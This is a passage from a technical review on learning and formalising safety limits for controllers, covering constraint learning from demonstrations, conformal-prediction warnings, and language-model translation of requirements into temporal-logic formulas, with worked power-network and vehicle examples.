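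Qadri and colleagues tested the result by simulating a vehicle steering around a circular obstacle. One version of the vehicle was agile, and the other was sluggish, with less than half the control over speed and turning. The experts were trained policies that knew where the obstacle was, not people. The learned region resembled the tube that a standard solver computed from the true obstacle, and it was larger for the sluggish vehicle. Most of the errors were in places where the recordings contained little data. For the agile vehicle, the tube was barely larger than the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues think people assumed that the method recovers the obstacle itself because earlier research commonly used agile robots.

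### Different brakes, different limits

The tube depends on what the equipment can do. A vehicle moving at speed v that can slow at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car that slows at 8 m/s² needs 400/16 = 25 m, and a loaded truck that slows at 4 m/s² needs 50 m. Both have the same failure set, contact with the obstacle, but at this speed the tube starts 25 m from the obstacle for the car and 50 m for the truck.

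Recordings of the car will include moments when it is 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, so the learned limit will allow that state. The truck would need to start braking 20 m earlier to stop in time. If a runtime safety filter applies the car's limit to the truck and brakes fully at 25 m, the truck hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

The truck does better if an engineer uses the car's limit to train a new policy for the truck. That policy has to keep the truck out of the forbidden region for the whole journey, and because the truck has weaker brakes, it can only do that by starting to brake at 50 m. Qadri and colleagues argue that retraining under a borrowed limit is safe in general, provided that some policy can satisfy the limit and that training finds it. The usual drawback is excess caution. A car trained on the truck's limit would start braking at 50 m when 25 m is enough. The main danger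 is therefore in using a learned limit as a direct check on the current state of a different system.

Equipment on a power network changes too. Suppose the evening load would pull the voltage at the end of a line down to 0.92, but a battery can raise it by 0.03, to 0.95. The operators allow that load because they have the battery, so a limit learned from their records will permit it. If half the battery later fails, the same load leaves the voltage at about 0.935. Switching the customers to a longer line has a similar effect, because the same load then causes a larger voltage drop. Growth in demand takes the network to states that the recordings never covered. In each case the voltage band is unchanged but the learned limit is out of date, so the operator needs new recordings or a new calculation, and fresh approval.

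Qadri and colleagues suggest, as future work, recovering the failure set by learning a separate limit from each of several systems with different dynamics, then forbidding only the states that all the limits forbid. With the car and the truck, this would give the car's limit of 25 m, which is still much larger than the obstacle, so the approach needs at least one system that can stop almost instantly.

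When the operator already knows the failure set, as with a voltage band, it is simpler to write that set down and calculate the tube from a current model of the equipment. Learning from demonstrations makes more sense for limits that nobody has written down. In those cases, learning also has an advantage if the equipment stays the same, because the learned limit already includes the time needed to react.

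### Stopping a recording

Good demonstrations take skill and time, and so does guiding a controller during training. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs much less human effort. A person watches recordings of an existing policy and stops each one when the behavior starts to look unsafe. The program stores the state at that moment, called an error state, and later warns whenever the system comes too close to a stored error state.

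"Too close" is a distance r, and conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating predictions, is the way to choose it. For each of the N error states, the program measures the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others. It sorts these distances and sets r to the k-th smallest, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

and ε is the share of missed warnings that the operator will accept. With 25 error states and ε = 0.2, k is 21. The reasoning is that if the next error state comes from the same source as the first 25, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 26, so it will probably lie within r of a known one. A refined version also uses the safe recordings, comparing the distance to the nearest error state with the distance to the nearest safe state. This produced fewer false alarms.

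The guarantee is that if the person would have stopped a future run, the chance of the system giving no warning is at most ε. It holds for any measure of distance and for small samples. It has several conditions, which an operator should check one by one:

- The policy, the equipment and the starting conditions must be the same as in the recordings.
- The runs must be independent, and the person's idea of what is unsafe must not change.
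- The figure is an average over all the sets of recordings that might have been collected, so one particular set can do worse.
- Nothing limits false alarms. A system that warns constantly meets the guarantee.

The guarantee also concerns the person's judgement, so it offers no protection against a hazard that the person can't see in the recording.

The experiments required a modest amount of human labour. For a drone flying through a gate in simulation, one researcher watched 200 recordings and stopped 45. The average share of missed warnings stayed below the chosen ε. For a drone flying around furniture in a real room, one researcher watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52. The corrected drone flew higher over the table and no longer went through the ladder.

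These policies failed often, which made error states easy to collect. The smallest miss rate ε that the method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of stopped runs, so guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% requires at least 99 stopped runs. If the policy fails once in 50 runs, someone has to watch about 5,000 recordings to collect that many.

A warning is useful only if the response to it is sensible. Feldman and colleagues tried several responses on a simulated drone that initially hit obstacles in 52% of runs. The simulator detected the collisions, so this test needed no human labels.

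| Response to the learned region | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 52% |
| Forbid the region in the drone's planning | 32% |
| Penalise entering the region | 30% |
| Switch to a backup mode that steers towards a recorded safe flight | 14% |

Forbidding or penalising the region, which is the obvious way to use a learned limit, reduced collisions by less than half. The altered policy led to flights in new places, particularly around the corners of obstacles, where the warning system had no error states to draw on. Changing the policy had broken the first condition of the guarantee. The backup mode worked better because the original policy stays in control until a warning occurs. Its 14% failure rate is still well above the 5% obtained by multiplying the original failure rate by the chosen ε of 0.1, although the average over a larger series of runs came close to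 what this calculation predicts. Feldman and colleagues call the calculation a heuristic because it assumes that the backup mode rarely fails.

They also calculate how much a change in conditions can weaken the guarantee. If d is the total variation distance between the old and new error states, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event, the system catches at least

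1 − ε − (N/(N + 1)) × (2d − d²)

of the new errors. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its proof supports this direction.) With 25 error states and ε = 0.05, a shift of only 0.1 could raise the miss rate from 5% to 23%. The actual loss depends on what the recordings left out. When the drone's recordings included some flights from both sides of the room, changing the mix of starting points made little difference. When they included only one side, the miss rate rose sharply as more flights started from the other.

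Several people can share the labelling if they agree on what is unsafe. To check this, Feldman and colleagues suggest building one region from each person's labels and testing whether it covers the other person's error states. If it doesn't, the operator can keep both regions and warn when the system enters either. This check would be sensible for a control room that works in shifts.

### Preferences from a crowd

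People often find it easier to compare two recordings than to judge one. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) use comparisons from people who want different things but share a sense of what is unsafe. For example, one driver may prefer speed and another comfort, but both prefer the run that stays on the road.

A simple approach fits one reward to all the comparisons and adds it to the reward for a new task. Lin and Brown prove that such a reward ranks every safe run above every unsafe one, as long as each person considers a violation worse than anything they could gain from it and the data are unlimited. But the reward also reflects the goals of whichever group supplied the most comparisons. Their method instead sorts the comparisons by the type of person who seems to have made them and learns a separate skill, or low-level policy, for each type. For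 a new task, a second policy chooses among these skills from moment to moment. Every skill reflects the caution that all the types share, so the combination should be cautious too.

Across six simulated tasks, the two versions of the method had average safety costs of 0.03 and 0.02, on a scale where 1.00 is the cost of training on the task reward alone. They earned 93% and 92% of the reward of a method that was given the true safety rule. Adding the fitted reward to the task reward with equal weight resulted in a cost of 0.05 and 82% of the reward. The skills also degraded much less when one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as each of the others.

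Lin and Brown computed these comparisons from known rewards rather than collecting them from people. They used 5,000 sets of 16 pairs for each simulated goal, or 80,000 comparisons. A person taking ten seconds per comparison would need about 220 hours for each goal. Using fewer sets or randomly reversing some of the answers reduced safety but had little effect on task performance. An operator who collected fewer comparisons and checked only task performance might therefore miss the drop in safety.

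The result is also hard to approve, because the method produces a collection of skills and no explicit limit. If the whole crowd shares a habit unrelated to safety, such as always charging batteries overnight, the skills will include that too.

### Choosing which demonstrations to request

Many demonstrations repeat what earlier ones have shown. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, reduce this repetition by choosing the start and end points of each new demonstration. Their program fits a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to the existing demonstrations to estimate where the boundary of the forbidden region lies and how uncertain that estimate is at each point. It then finds the most uncertain point on the estimated boundary and chooses a start and end so that the shortest safe route between them should touch the boundary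 there. The program adds the new demonstration to the data and repeats the process.

For a simulated quadcopter, the program classified 99.19% of 27,000 test points correctly as safe or unsafe (about 220 errors), compared with 94.23% (about 1,560 errors) when it chose the start and end points at random. On three tasks with a simpler vehicle, accuracy was between 99.56% and 100%, compared with 94.92% to 99.12% for random choice. The random method made most of its additional errors near the boundary, where accuracy matters most for control.

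An optimiser computed the demonstrations in these simulations. A person would have to provide fewer demonstrations than with random selection, but each would need to be close to the best possible route, because the method treats a detour as evidence of an obstacle. The method also requires a known model of how the system moves.

Collecting demonstrations outside a simulator would also be risky, because the most informative ones run along the parts of the forbidden region's edge whose position is least certain. In their experiments, Qiu and colleagues required an estimated probability of only 0.55 that a start or end point was safe, and only 0.3 for some points. An operator of a live network could hardly accept that risk, and would have to collect such demonstrations from staff working on a simulator.

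### Learning without unsafe data

The basic loop discovers the limit by training policies that break it, which is acceptable only in a simulator. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by using a model of the system, learned from safe recordings, to generate hypothetical violations. The program slightly changes the expert's actions in a short stretch of a recording and uses the model to predict the result. If the altered version would have earned more reward than the original, including the reward expected afterwards, the program treats it as forbidden.

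If the expert's run is the best possible one within the limit, an altered run that earns more must break the limit somewhere. The program combines this evidence with a mathematical test that searches the recordings for places where the expert stopped short of an available gain.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and the true forbidden region averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. The main comparison method, ICSDICE, averaged 0.425 even though it also received recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. On five simulated robots, violations were 34.6% to 96.8% lower than with ICSDICE, but one robot still broke the limit in about 18 of every 1,000 time steps.

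People would have to supply the reward and many expert recordings. The robot experiments used 50,000 recorded transitions (single steps from one state to the next) from an existing benchmark, so Zhang and colleagues did not measure the effort of collecting them.

The proof also assumes a perfect expert, whereas real operators act partly out of habit. If the staff of a network have always held the voltage near 1.00, the program will infer that they avoided a cheaper schedule at 0.96 for a reason, and will forbid it. A simpler experiment in the same paper gives some indication of how large such errors can be. The true limit was a boundary at position −3, and the program was given the form of the limit and had to estimate only the number. Its estimate was −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another, whose recorded run fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less well. The second estimate would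 close off a large strip of safe ground.

### Why a state is missing from the data

All methods that learn from safe recordings have to interpret why some behavior never appears in them, and there are several possible explanations. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, note that different sets of limits can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers usually choose the smallest set that fits, but this is a convention and provides little evidence of what the expert believed.

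| Why the state is missing | Example from a network | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It is dangerous | A voltage of 0.93 at the evening peak | An engineer stops a simulated run there and gives the reason |
| It is useless | Discharging the batteries at noon, when solar power is plentiful | A policy gains nothing by going there, under a reward that includes all the real costs |
| Nobody has been there | Hundreds of electric cars charging at 3 a.m. | A new demonstration or a simulation that starts nearby |

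Comparing rewards helps to rule out useless states only if the reward is complete. Suppose operators avoid cycling a battery several times a day because it wears out the cells, but the reward counts only the price of electricity. Frequent cycling then looks profitable, and because the operators never do it, the program labels it unsafe. The controller will behave reasonably until someone installs a battery that tolerates frequent cycling. It will then keep avoiding frequent cycling, and the safety rules will not show why.

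Telling dangerous states from unvisited ones is harder, because safe recordings contain neither, so the designer has to decide how to treat unfamiliar states. Some methods estimate the probability that each step is safe from its resemblance to the demonstrations, then multiply these probabilities over the whole run. A day of 96 steps, each rated 99% safe, scores 0.99⁹⁶, or 38%. A policy trained on such scores will avoid almost anything new. If the designer relaxes the test, a large enough reward can lead the policy into states that have only about a 50% chance of being safe.

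Papadopoulos and Vouros propose a compromise, a training method that discourages the policy from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than the most similar state in the demonstrations. The policy then has little incentive to seek out unfamiliar states, but it can still learn how to return from them to familiar ones. The resulting policy is more workable, but the method still treats unfamiliarity as a sign of danger and gives the operator no explicit limit to inspect.

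When a method does produce a limit, the operator can ask how many recordings are near each part of the boundary. If there are many, and the task gave the expert a reason to cross, that part probably reflects a real decision by the expert. Any part with no recordings nearby is a guess, which an experienced engineer may be able to correct in a few minutes.

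## Translating written requirements into formal rules

Many safety limits are already written down in grid codes, manuals and contracts, so an operator doesn't need to infer them from recordings. But someone has to translate them into formulas before a controller or a runtime safety filter can use them, and the people who know the requirements are rarely fluent in a formal language. A language model can write a formula in seconds, but checking whether it is right is harder.

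A formula can be wrong because of a wording error, where the written requirement does not express what its author means. For example, "The voltage must recover quickly" gives no deadline, and a translator cannot know which one the author had in mind. A formula can also be wrong because of a translation error, where the requirement is clear but the formula means something else, such as "eventually" instead of "always". Asking the author about the requirement can fix a wording error, but finding a translation error requires checking the formula.

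### How often the formula is wrong

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six language models from 2025 on 15 requirements taken from software projects. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a relative of STL that uses true-or-false statements over a sequence of steps instead of measured quantities. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers checked all 450 formulas by hand. The weakest model got 63% of its formulas right, and the strongest got 83%.

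The most common fault was leaving out part of the requirement, which happened 32 times. In 23 cases the formula could hold even though the requirement was broken. This is worse for safety because a monitor using the formula would not report the violation.

Some long requirements were easier to translate than short ones. Every model handled a complicated rule about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happened, because the sentence had the same structure as the formula. Only 17% of attempts succeeded on a short rule that allowed manual override except under two conditions. The typical answer was "always, if neither condition holds, override is permitted". This formula never forbids the override, because it requires nothing when either condition holds.

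It is also easy to reverse an implication when formalizing a rule for a power network. Suppose a battery may discharge except while a crew is working on the line. The formula "if no crew is on the line, discharging is permitted" does not protect the crew. The correct formula is "if the battery is discharging, no crew is on the line." Newcomb and Ochoa advise checking every implication in a complex requirement by hand.

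### Asking about the wording before translation

*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for wording errors before translation and asks the requirement's author about them. The paper distinguishes vagueness, where information is missing, from ambiguity, where the sentence has more than one plausible meaning. The examples below apply these categories to a power network.

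| Defect | Example | Question for the author |
|---|---|---|
| Vague time | "Restore the voltage soon after a fault." | Within how many seconds? |
| Vague number | "Discharge the battery when the voltage is low." | Below what value? |
| Vague logic | "Voltage below 0.95, battery discharging." | Does low voltage trigger the discharge, or must both always hold? |
| Ambiguous reference | "If the load exceeds the battery's output, reduce it." | Reduce the load or the output? |
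| Ambiguous meaning | "Within the next 30 seconds, if the voltage drops, discharge the battery." | 30 seconds from now, or from the drop? |

ClarifySTL addresses vagueness in requirements before translating them. A small language model, trained on examples of vague requirements, detects vagueness and identifies its type. A larger model then writes a question, the person who wrote the requirement answers it, and the larger model rewrites the requirement. This repeats until the small model detects no more vagueness.

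To detect ambiguity, the system generates several formulas from the same sentence, restates each one in ordinary language, and compares the restatements. Where they differ, the sentence probably has more than one meaning, and the system asks about that point. Three people with STL experience judged that 94.6% of these questions identified the real ambiguity. The figure was 67.1% when the model compared the formulas without restating them.

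Ten people answered ClarifySTL's questions about defective requirements from two public datasets. Between 91.5% and 98.4% of the resulting formulas were correct, depending on the dataset and the type of defect. When general-purpose models generated the questions and formulas instead, 58.3% to 82.4% were correct. Some of ClarifySTL's advantage may come from the translation step, because it used translators trained on each dataset, while the general-purpose models had only a few examples in their prompts.

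All ten participants had at least three years of experience with STL, so they knew what kind of detail a formula needs. A plant engineer without that background might give less useful answers. Each requirement took an average of 3.7 rounds.

The detectors were about 91% accurate on vagueness and 93% on ambiguity, compared with 79% and 72% for three computer science students with basic training in STL. But a language model had created these defects by rewriting clean requirements, and the detectors were trained on defects made the same way. Accuracy stayed close to 90% on defects already present in the two public datasets. Those datasets are also largely machine-generated, so the result may not carry over to an old operating manual.

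### A clear requirement with a wrong formula

An example that Fang and colleagues print shows how a translation error can survive careful clarification. The original requirement covers seconds 10 to 150 and states that if a signal x₁ exceeds 0.2, another signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks how much x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The system produces this formula:

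F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

The brackets give the time window in seconds, and the arrow means "if … then". In words, if x₁ exceeds 0.2 at some moment between seconds 10 and 150, then x₂ stays below 0.5 from second 0 to second 30.

Suppose x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, and x₂ is 0.4 up to and including second 30 and 5 after that. The "if" part is true because second 100 is inside the window. The "then" part is also true because x₂ was below 0.5 for the first 30 seconds. The formula therefore holds, even though x₂ stayed at 5 between seconds 100 and 130, when it should have been decreasing.

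The formula contains two mistakes. The 30 seconds count from time zero instead of from when x₁ crosses its threshold, and "decrease 0.5" has become "below 0.5". Together, these mistakes can also make the formula reject good behaviour, as the second signal below shows.

| Behaviour of x₂ (x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100) | Requirement | Printed formula | Repaired formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 until second 30, then 5 | Broken | Holds | Fails |
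| 5 until second 100, then a steady fall to 4 by second 130 | Met | Fails | Holds |

A repair has to start the clock at the crossing and measure the fall from there. An STL predicate compares values at a single moment, so it can't refer back to what x₂ was at second 100. The engineer can get around this by calculating two extra signals outside the formula. "First" is true only at the first reading in the window where x₁ exceeds 0.2, and "drop" is the value of x₂ at that reading minus its current value. The repaired formula is

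G[10,150](first → F[0,30](drop ≥ 0.5))

The formula "x₁ ≤ 0.2 until x₁ > 0.2" cannot pick out the first crossing, because Fang and colleagues use the stricter definition of "until", which requires the left side to still hold at the instant the right side becomes true. Since x₁ cannot be both above 0.2 and not above it, nothing satisfies the formula. Replacing "first" with the plain condition x₁ > 0.2 also fails, because it starts a new 30-second obligation at every moment x₁ remains above 0.2.

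Repairing the formula also raises questions that were not covered in the dialogue and that only the author can answer. The repaired formula requires x₂ to fall by at least 0.5 in total at some point within the 30 seconds, but the author might have meant 0.5 per second, or a fall that lasts for the whole period. It is also unclear whether x₁ "exceeds" 0.2 at second 10 if it was already above 0.2 before then.

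### Keeping several readings

A translator can return every reading that the grammar allows instead of asking a question. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". This can mean that the robot must avoid A wherever it goes, or only on the way to C. Under the second reading, a planner can send the robot through A to reach B.

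Their program uses a grammatical parser instead of a language model to find the sentence's structure. It keeps up to 40 parse trees, each a possible way of grouping the words, and uses fixed templates to convert each tree into a formula. It then merges equivalent formulas and adds their scores. For this instruction, it returns two formulas. One requires avoiding A only on the way to C and scores 68%, and the other requires avoiding A on both routes and scores 32%.

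These percentages reflect the parser's grammatical preferences, so an operator should not treat them as the probability of what the author meant. In a more extreme case, the robot has 10 seconds to get to B and a further 15 to get to C "while avoiding A". The parser assigns only 1% to the reading in which the robot avoids A throughout, but that is almost certainly the intended reading if A is a hole in the floor.

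On 12 test sentences, the program found every reading the researchers had identified by hand, and it returned a single formula for each of the seven unambiguous sentences. ChatGPT found 11 of the 14 readings of the five ambiguous sentences. The test sentences are short and all concern reaching and avoiding places within stated times. The program can't yet handle an instruction without a stated time, which excludes many real requirements.

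Fushimi and colleagues suggest showing the user the path a robot would take under each formula. The paths are much easier to compare than the formulas themselves. For a power network, the equivalent would be two plots of voltage and line loading for the same day, one under each formula.

A translator can also decline to answer when it is unsure. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies conformal prediction, the calibration method described earlier for warnings, to this decision. Its method aims to limit how often a wrong formula is accepted and reaches a running system. The usual form of conformal prediction guarantees that a set of candidates probably contains the correct formula, which is little help to an operator who has to deploy one of them.

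### Restating the formula until the author accepts it

Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, check the finished formula with its author, who never has to read any symbols. Their method is a loop:

1. A language model translates the requirement into an STL formula.
2. A separate component restates the formula in ordinary language, a step called back-translation. It receives only the formula.
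3. The author accepts the restatement or writes a correction.
4. The language model uses the correction to write a new formula, and the loop returns to step 2. It ends when the author accepts or after ten rounds.

In one run, the requirement was that a projector blind remain closed for the next 5 minutes. The first formula used "eventually", and the restatement read "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". After a correction that one instant was not enough, the next formula used "always".

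Ye and Yin argue that translating a formula back into words is easier than translating a requirement into a formula, because the formula already contains exact thresholds, times and logical connections. Step 2 withholds the requirement from the model that restates the formula, because the model might otherwise describe what the formula should mean instead of what it does mean. *claimcheck* (2026) supports this with evidence from four languages used for computer-checked proofs and programs. The detection rate for faulty specifications fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points when the restating model could see the requirement.

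For the main experiment, Ye and Yin randomly sampled 500 requirements from a larger set written by five experts on driver assistance, drones, smart homes and automated warehouse vehicles. Language models took the human author's role in the loop, comparing each restatement with the intended meaning and writing the corrections. In a separate study, real people used the loop on 40 requirements. The table shows both studies.

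| Translator | Correct at first attempt | Accepted by simulated author | Corrections per requirement, simulated | Accepted by real users | Corrections per requirement, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 | 3 of 40 | 7.43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 | 20 of 40 | 4.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 | 25 of 40 | 3.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 0.41 | 40 of 40 | 0.30 |
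| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% | 0.32 | 38 of 40 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 0.20 | 37 of 40 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.19 | 39 of 40 | 0.35 |

With the simulated author, the two strongest models rose from about 89% to 99.2%, usually without correction. The 3B model rose from 17.6% to 48.0% but needed more than five corrections per requirement. The smallest model hardly improved because it could not use the corrections. Given a requirement to keep a fan running for 240 seconds, it wrote a formula that required the fan to run forever, and it did not fix the time limit in ten rounds.

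The first-attempt percentage counts correct formulas, but the later one counts formulas that the simulated author accepted, whether or not they were correct. Ye and Yin's expert audit of 634 accepted formulas found that 629 (99.2%) were correct. If that rate holds for the strongest models, about 98.4% of their requirements ended with a correct formula, still a large improvement over the first attempt.

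They also tested the simulated author's judgement on 400 cases that experts had labelled as correct or incorrect. Three language models voted on each restatement and agreed with the experts in 398 cases, or 99.5%. They wrongly rejected one of the 249 correct formulas and wrongly accepted one of the 151 incorrect ones. Single models that compared the formula directly with the requirement agreed with the experts in 92.8% and 94.4% of cases, though on a different set of 500. These models were especially poor at recognising correct formulas with one time operator inside another, and one recognised only 14 of 42.

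Ye and Yin tested whether the corrections helped or the model simply benefited from more attempts. On a smaller set of requirements, they replaced each correction with a message that the formula was wrong and the model should try again, then measured how many of the final formulas were correct.

| Translator | With "try again" | With real corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.5% | 44.0% |
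| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 99.5% |

The "try again" scores are close to the same models' first-attempt scores on the full set. Nearly all the improvement therefore seems to come from the content of the corrections, so the author has to be able to explain what is wrong.

### The study with real users

In the user study, participants supplied 40 requirements of their own. Each requirement went through the loop with all seven translators, for a total of 280 sessions. Participants read each restatement and either accepted it or wrote a correction.

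Participants accepted a formula in 202 sessions, or 72.1%, after writing 730 corrections. This average is a poor guide to a tool that anyone would deploy, because it includes the three small models. With the four larger models, participants accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions and wrote only 102 corrections. Ordinary users can evidently use the method to reach a formula they are happy with.

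No expert checked the formulas that real users accepted, so the study doesn't show whether they were correct. The expert audit covered formulas accepted by the simulated author. Ye and Yin also don't state how many people took part. The 280 sessions reuse the same 40 requirements, so they provide less evidence than 280 separate requirements would. Other researchers have tested how well people judge whole sets of rules, but this study measured only whether people accepted single formulas.

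Another simulation by Ye and Yin, in which the simulated author accepted wrong formulas 10% of the time, gives some idea of the effect of careless acceptance. With the 7B model, the acceptance rate rose to 92.0%, while the share of correct formulas fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. With the strongest model, the acceptance rate reached 100%, and the share of correct formulas fell by only 2.1 percentage points, to 97.4%.

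An author is more likely to accept a wrong formula from a weak translator because there are more chances to miss an error. If a formula stays wrong for ten rounds and the author has a 10% chance of missing the error each time, the chance of accepting it at some point is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Operators should therefore not measure quality by the acceptance rate. It would also be sensible to pass a requirement to a specialist after three or four failed rounds instead of letting a tired author continue.

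### Why acceptance is not proof

Ye and Yin state that an author's acceptance does not prove that the formula matches the requirement. The author approves a restatement of the formula, and the restatement can be wrong. In one of their runs, the requirement applied when solar generation was greater than household demand. The formula was correct from the start, but the restatement said "not equal to" household demand. The simulated author rejected it ten times, and the session ended without a result. A similar error could instead make a wrong formula look right. Fang and colleagues had two annotators check GPT-4o's restatements against the formulas, and 95.2% preserved the full meaning.

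An accurate restatement can also hide an omission. One requirement was that whenever a driver presses the hazard switch or the car places an automatic emergency call, the hazard lights must start flashing within 0.5 seconds. After seven rounds, the simulated author accepted

(switch → F[0,0.5] flash) ∧ (call → F[0,0.5] flash)

where ∧ means "and". The formula has no "always" around it, so it applies only at time zero. If the driver presses the switch ten seconds into the journey, the lights can stay off without breaking the rule. The restatement described two trigger-and-response rules that must both hold, which sounds complete unless the reader notices that "whenever" has gone.

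A third run ended with a formula that no flight could satisfy. A drone had to reach an altitude of 78 to 82 metres within 40 seconds and stay there for the following 5 minutes. The first candidate translated this correctly, requiring the drone to be in the band at some moment in the first 40 seconds and remain there for 300 seconds. The simulated author rejected it. In the eighth round, the simulated author accepted a formula requiring the drone to be outside the band until it is inside the band and stays there. Ye and Yin also use the stricter definition of "until", under which the drone would have to be both outside and inside the band at the moment of arrival.

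### Trying the formula on example signals

Errors like these are easier to find by running the formula on examples than by rereading it. A recording in which the driver presses the hazard switch at second 10 and the lights stay off would expose the missing "always", just as the signal with the late crossing exposed the error in the ClarifySTL formula. Software can also search for a signal that satisfies the formula, and would find none for the drone formula. The author can supply examples without formal training, but needs a clear idea of which behaviour is acceptable.

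The examples used to test a translated formula should include both good and bad behaviour. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that pairs each requirement with one sequence of events that satisfies it and one that breaks it. Formulas from the best of three translation systems gave the right answer on the good sequence 71% to 80% of the time and on the bad sequence 75% to 81% of the time, but on both only 46% to 61% of the time. Testing with only one kind of example would have made the system look much more accurate than it was.

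Most of those failures came from connecting the words of a requirement to actual conditions in the simulated environment, a step that many translation studies leave out. For instance, the system had to recognise that a "glass for alcoholic beverage" is the object labelled "wine glass". The same system was 100% accurate when the requirements used placeholders, as in "statement 1 until statement 2", but only 46% to 60% accurate when it also had to make these connections in a simulated warehouse, traffic system or rescue operation. English and colleagues used older and mostly small language models for this step, and current ones probably do better.

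On a power network, this step means matching a phrase such as "the voltage at the end of the line" to a particular meter. Back-translation does little to catch a wrong match, since the restatement will read "end-of-line voltage" whichever meter the formula uses. A recording from a known incident is a better test, because a formula that uses the wrong meter will not detect the incident.

### Checking formulas against existing safety rules

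A formula can express exactly what its author intended and still conflict with a safety rule that the author forgot or never knew. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoSafeLTL, a system that checks for such conflicts automatically. It converts the new formula and each existing rule into automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions that represent every sequence of events the formula or rule allows. It then tests whether the rule allows every sequence that the formula allows. If not, it finds a counterexample. One language model explains the counterexample, and another rewrites the formula.

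On 300 navigation tasks, between 98% and 100% of the initial formulas failed the check, depending on the model. After the loop of checks and repairs, none did. The initial failure rate is less alarming than it sounds because the check is very strict. For example, a formula that only requires a battery to be full by 6 p.m. would fail against a rule on line loading, because it would still allow lines to overload. An engineer could make the formula pass immediately by joining the existing rules to it with "and", but would then have to make sure that the task was still possible.

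The repairs can also change the task. Li and colleagues trained their translator in three stages, and the last taught it to repair unsafe formulas. Its consistency with the original request fell from 94.7% after the first stage to 91.1% after the third, a drop they accept because they put safety first. In their example, the driver's request begins with going straight for 200 metres. The repaired formula requires the car either to do this at some point or never to do it, which every possible journey satisfies. Because the instruction still appears in the formula but no longer has any effect, the person who wrote the request should see a restatement of the formula after the repair as well as before it.

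The check also passes any formula that no sequence of events can satisfy, such as the impossible drone formula. Such a formula allows no sequences, and therefore none that break a rule, so it would pass against any safety rule.

Human review finds mistakes that a mathematical proof can miss. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports on 300 specifications for computer programs, in which reviewers and proof attempts uncovered 14 errors. Reviewers alone found nine, proof attempts alone found two, and both found the other three. In all nine cases that only reviewers caught, the researchers had already completed a proof, but they had proved the wrong statement.

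## Which decisions leave the operator and which remain

Reviewers can recognise a wrong specification only if they have some idea of what the right one would look like. An engineer who tunes a voltage penalty by hand develops that idea while doing it. If a language model does the tuning instead, the operator still makes some of the decisions, the model makes others, and a few are not made by anyone.

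### Who decides what in RL2

In RL2, a language model writes and revises the penalty functions. RL2 is a useful example because Yang and colleagues describe the procedure in enough detail to trace most of the decisions. They acted as the operator in their experiments.

| Decision | Who makes it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits, such as 0.95 to 1.05 | Operator | States them in the opening prompt |
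| Weight on operating cost | Operator | Sets the number directly |
| Acceptable number of violations | Operator | Sets the threshold between "good" and "bad" functions |
| Test day | Nobody named | The procedure requires a "typical day" but gives no one the job of choosing it |
| Penalty shape | Language model | Writes it as code |
| Penalty weight | Language model | Includes it as a number in the code |
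| Revision after a bad test | Language model | Rewrites the code, with no approval step |
| Revision after a failure in service | Nobody | The procedure ends with the last round of training |
| Whether one severe violation is worse than many mild ones | Nobody | The answer follows from the penalty shape, and no step puts the question to a person |

The operator sets the weight on cost but only partly controls the trade-off between money and safety, which also depends on the penalty weight. The language model sets that weight "implicitly", in the words of Yang and colleagues. The operator never sees the price that the ratio of the two weights puts on each violation.

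Suppose the reward counts euros with a weight of 1, and the generated function charges 5,000 times the distance outside the band, averaged over 33 buses. One bus at 0.93 for one 15-minute step then costs

5,000 × 0.02 / 33 = 3.03 euros

A well-trained policy will let the bus voltage sag whenever that saves more than 3.03 euros. If the language model raises the penalty to 10,000 in the next round, this threshold doubles to 6.06 euros. If the operator doubles the weight on cost, the threshold under the original function halves to 1.52 euros, but the model can cancel that change by doubling its penalty. In RL2, the language model sets the penalty after the operator sets the weight, so the model determines the final threshold.

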